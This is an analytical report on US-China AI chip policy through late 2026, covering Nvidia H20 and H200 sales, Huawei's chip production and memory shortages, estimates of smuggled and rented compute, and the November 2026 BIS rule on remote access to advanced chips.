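China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to question it about alleged backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access) in the H20 chip. State media then called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the government barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In August, officials told companies to stop buying H20s. Nvidia halted production, leaving about 700,000 promised chips undelivered (The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*).

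Because Washington's conditions require H200 chips to pass through the United States, Chinese officials began to worry that they might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The Chinese regulator also questioned optional Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location. Nvidia said it could not use the software to control chips or switch them off.

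These worries are reasonable for government systems, but they probably don't explain the whole policy. Officials who thought the H200 was compromised would probably not have let ByteDance and Tencent import 10,000 each. In May 2026 Beijing blocked an Nvidia gaming chip designed for the Chinese market (The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*), which suggests officials were also protecting domestic chipmakers.

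Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) compares China's chip policy to its treatment of Visa and Mastercard. For years Beijing kept both out of domestic payments and accepted worse service while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. The commentary also argues that the H20 ban taught Chinese officials not to rely on American supplies that Washington might cut off again. Its claim that Chinese companies do not need American chips is less convincing. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

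### How many H200s arrived

Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials considered requiring H200 buyers to buy domestic chips too. In January they reportedly told customs to block the H200, then approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. By March, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang believed that the US and Chinese governments had both cleared the sales, and he restarted production (dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026)). But Beijing again discouraged buyers and required its economic planning agency to approve every purchase.

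| Date | Approved or planned | Delivered to mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40,000 to 80,000 planned by mid-February | None |
| January 2026 | Beijing reportedly clears over 400,000 for three firms | None |
| May 2026 | US licences for ten firms, up to 75,000 each | None |
| August 2026 | Beijing approves a few purchases | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent |
| Early November 2026 | About 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong | About 10,000 each to several firms |

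Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. This was close to a refusal because Hong Kong has limited data centre capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts before cooling, more than the roughly 581 megawatts of capacity in all of Hong Kong's data centres combined.

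Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, but the sales figure may include other Hopper products and chips that never left Hong Kong. Tens of thousands of licensed H200s had therefore probably reached the mainland, out of as many as 750,000 that Washington had approved by May.

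On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China and left them out of its sales forecast, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and the company faced growing scrutiny of its Chinese business. The day before the announcement, BIS had also restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

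### Leverage when the buyer declines

Chinese companies wanted more H200s than their government would let them buy. As long as the US licensed more H200s than Beijing allowed in, Beijing's import limits restricted sales more than American controls did. Washington could still slow Chinese developers by refusing licences, but that threat became weaker once Beijing had shown that it would accept some of the slowdown itself.

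The H200 was also a weak bargaining offer, because Beijing had little reason to make concessions for access to a chip it was keeping out. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi in May 2026, and there is no public sign that China conceded anything in exchange for the H200.

SemiAnalysis suspected in September 2025 that China was feigning indifference to Nvidia's H20 to get a stronger Blackwell chip, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* (2025). Washington offered the H200 three months later, which fits that theory, though Nvidia's lobbying could explain the offer just as well. Beijing continued to refuse after getting this better offer, which suggests that the refusal was more than a bluff.

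SemiAnalysis also reported that Chinese negotiators were asking for looser limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than for lithography machines or access to TSMC. If so, Beijing valued parts for its own AI chips more than finished American chips. Offering memory would then give the US more bargaining power than offering the H200, but selling it would help Huawei make the chips that reduce American leverage.

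### Huawei's chips and their rivals

In 2026 Huawei began selling the 950PR, a successor to the 910C that is mainly for inference. It scheduled the 950DT, which has much faster memory, for the end of the year. The table uses Huawei's own specifications for the 950 series, which it announced in September 2025. The B200 is one of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
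|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Huawei 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 192 | 8.0 |

The 950 series is slower than the older 910C by total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses. Unlike the 910C, it supports 8-bit floating-point calculations, which many recent models use, so the 950PR may be more useful for serving those models than its TPP suggests. Because Huawei's chips differ in speed, the number it ships is a poor guide to how much computing power it adds.

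Huawei expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). It has since brought forward its next chip, the 960DT, to early 2027 and promised yearly upgrades through 2029, according to Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026).

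Huawei's largest customers also compete with it in cloud computing, so some are developing their own chips. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it claims are comparable to Nvidia's H20. CSIS reports that at least nine Chinese companies, including Baidu and Cambricon, have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. Another designer, MetaX, says that in May 2026 it began mass-producing a chip made entirely with domestic processes.

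### SMIC and the shortage of memory

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis projected shipments of 805,000. Much of the difference may come from dies that TSMC had made for Huawei before the United States stopped the trade. SemiAnalysis put that stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies and expected Huawei to use it up by about mid-2026. Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 therefore overstate what China could manufacture on its own.

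Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026. SMIC manufactures them on its N+3 process, which Tom's Hardware classes with the 7-nanometre generation. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to process 45,000 wafers (silicon discs) a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, and 80,000 by 2027. SMIC reportedly aims to reach 100,000.

The dies in the 910C measure 665 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, so a wafer has room for about 80 of them. If 40 percent work, as the Financial Times reported in early 2025, one wafer yields 32 good dies, enough for 16 processors at two dies each. A tenth of SMIC's projected 2025 capacity would then be enough for about 860,000 processors a year, before losses in packaging. There is no reliable public figure for SMIC's yield on N+3, and the 950PR is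 a different chip, but the calculation suggests that SMIC may not be the tightest limit.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably limits how many AI chips China can make. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese companies had stockpiled 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month before the December 2024 controls took effect. That was enough for about 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips, and SemiAnalysis expected it to run out by the end of 2025. Chinese companies have since bought memory through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. Huawei says it designs its own HBM for the 950 series but has not named the manufacturer.

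The shortage has raised the price of Chinese AI chips. Huawei's 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan early in 2026 and more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) by September, while the list price of the upcoming 950DT had passed 250,000 yuan, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices too.

China's best hope for a domestic supply of HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, but CXMT now looks unlikely to come close to that number. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that in October 2026 CXMT was still preparing limited production of HBM3E, an advanced version. Only 20 to 30 percent of its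 chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One person familiar with the tests said the product performed more like the previous generation.

CXMT has plenty of money to keep trying to make HBM. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and new factories could roughly double its capacity of about 300,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). But the high price of ordinary memory also means that CXMT gives up more revenue when it uses wafers for HBM, most of which fails.

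CXMT has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes on older lithography machines. China's own lithography industry is tiny, so CXMT must buy most of these machines from foreign suppliers. The United States and its allies could therefore slow its expansion by further restricting equipment and spare parts, whereas an order for finished memory only affects chips that CXMT does not make. SemiAnalysis recommended adding CXMT to the US sanctions list. CXMT's dependence on foreign equipment is stronger evidence of the power to slow China than anything in the H200 affair, because Beijing cannot replace these supplies by telling companies to buy domestic products.

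### From 2 percent to 90 percent

Claims about Chinese chip supply range from Huawei producing 1 to 2 percent of Nvidia's computing capacity to Chinese suppliers meeting up to 90 percent of domestic demand by 2028.

A rough calculation supports the low figure. Huawei's planned 750,000 950PRs would have the processing performance of about 380,000 H100s. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia (2026), and $107.6 billion in the next. If Nvidia earned about $50,000 per chip, including networking, it was selling almost 8 million chips a year. If each matched a B200, Huawei's 950PRs would have about 2 percent of the processing performance of Nvidia's chips. Counting the higher 4-bit speeds of Nvidia's latest chips would reduce that to little more than 1 percent, while including the 910Cs and 950DTs that Huawei also sells would raise it.

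J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis gave higher estimates, expecting Huawei and Cambricon together to make more than a million AI chips in 2026. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who favours strict controls, compared Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's by multiplying projected chip output by processing performance. He estimated that Huawei's total would be 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because he expected Nvidia's to grow faster.

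The 90 percent figure is at the optimistic end of market forecasts. The 50 percent that CSIS cites for 2026 is a projection by the research firm TrendForce. According to 24 Chasa's *HUAWEI представя авангардна рамка за разработване на чипове*, Morgan Stanley's chief China economist, Xing Ziqiang, said his colleagues expected China to reach 50 percent in graphics processors by 2027 or 2028.

Both extremes could still be true, because one compares a single Chinese company with Nvidia's worldwide output, while the other counts all Chinese suppliers but only their sales in China. If Chinese companies supplied 90 percent of a $60 billion domestic market, they would earn $54 billion, about an eighth of Nvidia's current annual data-centre revenue. That money would buy less computing power than the same amount spent on Nvidia's chips if Chinese chips remained less efficient.

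The word "demand" is also a problem because a 90 percent market share in 2028 would not prove that China had enough chips. If Beijing blocks imports, domestic suppliers can have nearly the whole market without meeting customers' needs. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but had received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed the document. If it is genuine, those chips were all Chinese but met only 8 percent of what the company wanted.

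### Should Washington sell or withhold?

Supporters of sales to China argue that developers who use Nvidia's chips and software will keep buying them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers and less money to improve its products. They also argue that the revenue would pay for American research. Huang argued that China would have AI in any case, and that the choice was whether its market would run on American technology. Kessler of BIS said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security).

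The case for denying sales is that Chinese developers are short of computing power now, while any benefit from their dependence is uncertain and would come later. A cluster of 10,000 H200s has more processing performance than the roughly 25,000 chips that trained GPT-4, if those were A100s, as is widely believed. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about 1.6 times the performance of all the 950PRs that Huawei planned to make in 2026, so selling them freely could have more than doubled that year's supply.

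China's purchases give little support to the argument that selling it chips keeps it dependent on American technology. Nvidia sold China more chips than ever in the year to January 2025, but China kept investing in Huawei and SMIC. In 2026 Beijing rejected most of the H200s while Huawei's sales grew. Supporters of selling can plausibly reply that the H20 ban had already destroyed Chinese trust, but Washington cannot easily restore that trust, since Chinese buyers know the next administration could reverse the policy again.

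Selling H200s would also have done little to hurt Huawei in 2026, because Huawei could not make enough chips to meet its orders. It might have lost some help from customers adapting software to its Ascend chips. That loss could become important when Chinese supply catches up, but in the short term American sales would mostly have added to China's computing power.

The claim about research money is weak at present. Sales of licensed Hopper chips to China were about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The company's total revenue doubled from a year earlier. China could matter more if AI spending elsewhere fell. Huang estimated that China's AI chip market could be worth $50 billion a year.

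The shortage strengthens the case for denying China American chips if the aim is to slow it over the next few years. The long-term case is less clear, because each year without American chips gives Chinese developers more practice with domestic ones.

### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the United States restricted them. It began a large national programme in 2014 and 2015, and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips, according to CSIS. The government wanted domestic producers to supply 70 percent of the chips China used by 2025, but they supplied about 30 percent.

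CSIS argues that the controls gave Chinese suppliers willing customers, which Beijing's subsidies had not done. Chinese companies had avoided domestic chips and tools because foreign ones were better. Once they feared losing access to foreign supplies, they had reason to accept worse products and help improve them. The timing supports this for chipmaking equipment, where Chinese suppliers gained market share much faster after 2022 than in the previous eight years of state support. They now sell 40 percent of the etching and film-deposition tools used in China.

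But Beijing also forced some of this demand. In 2024 it reportedly told telecoms companies to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and it later blocked AI chips that Washington was willing to sell. The H20 ban may have made Beijing more determined to keep out foreign chips, but China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard shows that it excludes foreign suppliers even without American sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy restricts foreign companies as domestic ones become more capable.

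The controls have therefore probably sped up the adoption of Chinese chips more than their production. Most of the money and ambition would have been there without the controls, and limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have made manufacturing harder. Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limits by stacking circuits, and says this could match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. TSMC plans to begin mass production at 1.4 nanometres in 2028. Even if Huawei succeeds, it would need far more HBM than China can yet make.

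## 2026: smuggled chips, rented computing power and the November rule

Besides the chips that Huawei can make and Nvidia can lawfully sell, Chinese developers use chips smuggled into China and rent others in data centres abroad. By one estimate, smuggling and rental supplied about half of China's AI compute at the start of 2026. In November, BIS issued a rule aimed mainly at rental. Most of the evidence here concerns US power to slow Chinese AI, though Beijing's reaction to the rule gives some idea of what China might bargain for.

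### China's computing power by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) adds up the chips that China has bought, made, smuggled and rented. It counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would perform as many 8-bit operations per second as those chips.

| Source | Period | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lawful purchases | 2020 to 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
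| Domestic production | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rental abroad | Early 2026 | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for lawful purchases is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit doesn't measure memory speed, the H20's main strength. The total therefore understates how useful China's lawfully purchased chips are for serving models.

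Much of what ChinaTalk counts as domestic production may have come from Taiwan, and Huawei can't order more from there. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, from some 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 two-die 910Cs. Those processors contain about 1.9 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million that SemiAnalysis believes TSMC made for Huawei.

The estimate for rented computing power is the least certain. ChinaTalk started with known projects, such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and added ranges for Tencent, Alibaba and others. It then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered deals. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

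Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, compared with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. Most of the difference is rented compute, since Epoch AI counts only chips inside China and ChinaTalk's total without rental is 1.8 million. Within China, Epoch AI attributes about 200,000 more H100-equivalents to smuggling than ChinaTalk does, and somewhat fewer to lawful purchases and Chinese production.

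The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI and both built on the same earlier smuggling estimate. A companion article by Nick Corvino is better support, because he worked separately, starting from the compute needed to train and serve China's models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech claiming that the country's AI compute reached 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) by the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials were counting 16-bit operations, which is not far from either estimate for chips inside China, but only half as many if they were counting 8-bit operations.

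### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the trade in two ways: from chips that left lawful supply chains ("diversion") and from chips on sale in China ("resale"). Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should be about the same.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled into China, Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

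A simplified version of the estimate shows how much it depends on the assumed detection rate. Suppose that three-quarters of the chips in the largest case and half of those in the next largest reached China. Together with the smaller cases, that makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch AI's typical 20 percent discount for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 600,000. If they detect 10 percent, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80 percent, it is less than 200,000. Epoch AI chose 25 percent as its central value partly because similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, though the comparison is loose. Its full model, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of 530,000.

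The resale model multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. Chinese law does not forbid selling chips under US export controls, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 and the New York Times nearly 100. The model assumed 38 to 150 dealers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and much larger dealers in mid-2025, when the H20 ban pushed up demand. The median estimate, including an addition for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, was 700,000.

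Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 combines the two, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end would mean that most smuggling has already led to an investigation or an indictment, while the high end would mean that smuggled chips made up most of the AI compute inside China.

By this estimate, smuggling grew from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds. Most of the remaining growth came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which is equivalent to more than two H100s. ChinaTalk assumed fewer Blackwells and estimated 312,000 for 2025. Its estimate for that year had been 240,000 until prosecutors announced a single large case, which suggests that none of these medians is very reliable.

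### The cases behind the estimate

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the allegedly smuggled compute, and Epoch AI treated neither as proven. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors trace $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went there.

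The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Megaspeed has denied breaking US export rules, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. The other 50,000 could be in storage, in transit or at sites not included in the count. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China, which would reduce the publicly alleged total from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

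Other cases are much smaller. One involved 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal, are believed to have reached China. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through a front company, according to a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a separate case, police in Singapore arrested nine people in February 2025.

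The committee blames the scale of smuggling on weak enforcement and penalties too small to deter it. Arrests also tend to come late. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments, but those chips are already in China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors made the allegations public long after BIS put shipments to the suspected customer on hold. American officials have little chance of inspecting goods once they reach China. According to a congressional letter about chipmaking tools that the committee quotes, visits need Chinese permission, take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort.

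Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones. Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair a large cluster.

A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, but did not publish the evidence. The House committee has also accused DeepSeek of training on restricted Nvidia chips. Such claims may be true, but training a Chinese model on Blackwells does not by itself prove smuggling, because the developer could have used the chips in Malaysia without bringing any to China.

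### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

US export controls apply when goods, software or technology change hands or cross a border. A company that rents out computing time sends its customer none of these. For this reason, BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

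The October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. By the middle of the decade, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies understood that a Chinese firm could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

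Some Chinese companies seem to have gone further and bought chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. It became unclear whether this was allowed after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Blackwells were among the chips at issue. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that such purchases required a licence wherever the subsidiary was located (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). The bureau maintained that this had been the law since 2023. The guidance did not settle whether the subsidiaries could rent chips instead.

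By then Chinese companies were renting on a large scale. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those B200s are equivalent to about 82,000 H100s, or 8 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented computing power. ByteDance's deployment also casts doubt on ChinaTalk's view that the delay in sending data to and from China makes rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. The chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with each other, so the engineers' distance from them matters little. One of ChinaTalk's readers suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a greater obstacle than the delay.

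There is a reasonable case for not restricting rental. Washington can press the owner of a chip in Malaysia to cut off a customer, but it cannot recover a chip sold to Shenzhen. Rental income goes to American and allied companies, and Chinese engineers who rent Nvidia chips keep writing software for those chips rather than for Huawei's.

But cutting off a customer works better against inference than against training. A company that serves its users from rented chips loses that service when the contract ends, while one that has finished training a model can keep the parameters and use them elsewhere. The House committee therefore wants the law to treat remote access to a controlled chip like an export.

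### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Some reports give earlier dates, which refer to its announcement. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

BIS said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd thing to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The timing may be related to Megaspeed. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed.

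#### The threshold

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit also covers companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, as well as foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's speed, and the rule adds up the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

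12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without passing the limit, or up to 333 B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each.

The threshold is low for a data centre. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s would exceed it about 108 times over, and DeepSeek's V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, or 2.7 times the threshold. But the threshold does not limit how long a customer may use the computing power. At the threshold of 757 H100s, the 2.8 million GPU-hours behind V3 would take about five months. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a leading 2026 model abroad, but not one comparable to the best models of late 2024.

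Customers cannot get around the limit by splitting a training run between sites, because the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one. But several unconnected data centres could each provide 700 H100s for inference, so the rule probably restricts training more than inference.

The National Law Review points out that data centres inside the United States are not covered, because the chips there have never left the country. A Chinese company that lost its chips in Johor could in principle rent the same chip model in Virginia, where American officials could watch it more closely.

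#### Who has to check, and what they may still do

Sellers must now obtain the data centre's own records on who its clients are and whether Chinese owners control them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. This shifts much of the enforcement work from a small agency to companies with a commercial interest in the sale.

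The rule also covers chips that have already been delivered. If an operator starts providing more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case rather than presume denial, so it could let a good deal of rental continue.

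A data centre may exceed the threshold if the chips only run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that users see, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. This exemption could be large for ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendations. It is also hard to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model and an inspector would need to see what software they were running.

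Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates need one too, except in deals that involve only preapproved companies. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. These companies are still subject to the 12 million TPP limit, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence but needs permission to rent many of them to ByteDance.

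The rule also tightens the checks on Chinese-designed chips. Foundries could previously treat some advanced designs as unrestricted if the chips had few enough transistors. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule removes most of those options for designers from China and the five countries, who now generally need BIS approval or authorisation.

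#### Was renting ever lawful?

BIS now argues that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered rentals in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. The National Law Review is openly sceptical, with reason, because BIS had given the industry little warning of such a reading. If it is upheld, a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer may have needed a licence from the start.

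WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule without the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control access to chips in the same way as exports. BIS had supported the bill, and the House passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. The limit on new shipments looks the safest legally, because BIS has long regulated what buyers do with exported goods. The requirement that existing data centres get a licence to keep serving their customers is more open to challenge, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

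### What enforcement could remove

The effect on Chinese developers depends on how many data centres comply and how many licences BIS grants. The table applies three assumed success rates for enforcement to ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025. The rates are illustrations, not forecasts, and enforcement may not work equally well against renting and smuggling.

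| Enforcement | Assumed share stopped | Rented compute removed (H100-equivalents) | Range | Smuggling prevented per year | China's total after losing rental |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 90% | 920,000 | 540,000 to 1.6 million | 430,000 | 1.9 million |
| Partial | 50% | 510,000 | 300,000 to 900,000 | 240,000 | 2.3 million |
| Weak | 10% | 100,000 | 60,000 to 180,000 | 50,000 | 2.7 million |

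Full enforcement would remove about a third of China's compute, even assuming that a tenth of rental continues through contracts below the threshold and for recommender systems. It would probably remove a larger share of the compute suited to training, since the rented chips include many of the newest. Weak enforcement would change China's total compute by less than the error in the estimates.

Chinese companies could make up some of the loss. If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong, those chips would replace almost two-thirds of the compute that full enforcement would remove. A crackdown on rental would also attract more smugglers by raising the price of smuggled chips, as the H20 ban apparently did in 2025.

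None of this could have happened by December, since existing data centres have until February to apply. But Washington has begun to act against companies in the region. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), a page that also summarises later notices, lists seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that BIS added to the Entity List on 23 November. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions. Shortly before the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Investigators could compare these disclosures with sellers' records, and a large gap between chips imported and electricity used would be hard to explain.

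### Location checks and the bills in Congress

Another way to catch smuggling is to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur takes longer than that to reply to a server in Singapore, either it has moved or its connection is poor. The check gives only a rough area, but that is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China.

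The Chip Security Act would require exporters to build location checks into controlled chips. The SIA (2026), the US chip industry's trade body, opposes the bill, calling the technology "untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that it could damage trust in American products. The concern about trust has some merit in China, where officials have already questioned Nvidia about hidden access to the H20, but it has less when the chips are ones China is not supposed to have. Location checks would not prevent rental, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is.

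The House committee supports both bills and several others. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern. The SCALE Act would tie the chips China may buy to what it can mass-produce itself. The MATCH Act would press allies to apply equipment controls to all of China and would restrict servicing of tools already there. None of them had become law when BIS issued its rule, and any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

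### Beijing's objection

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, but eight days after the rule's release, Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on selling three minerals to the United States.

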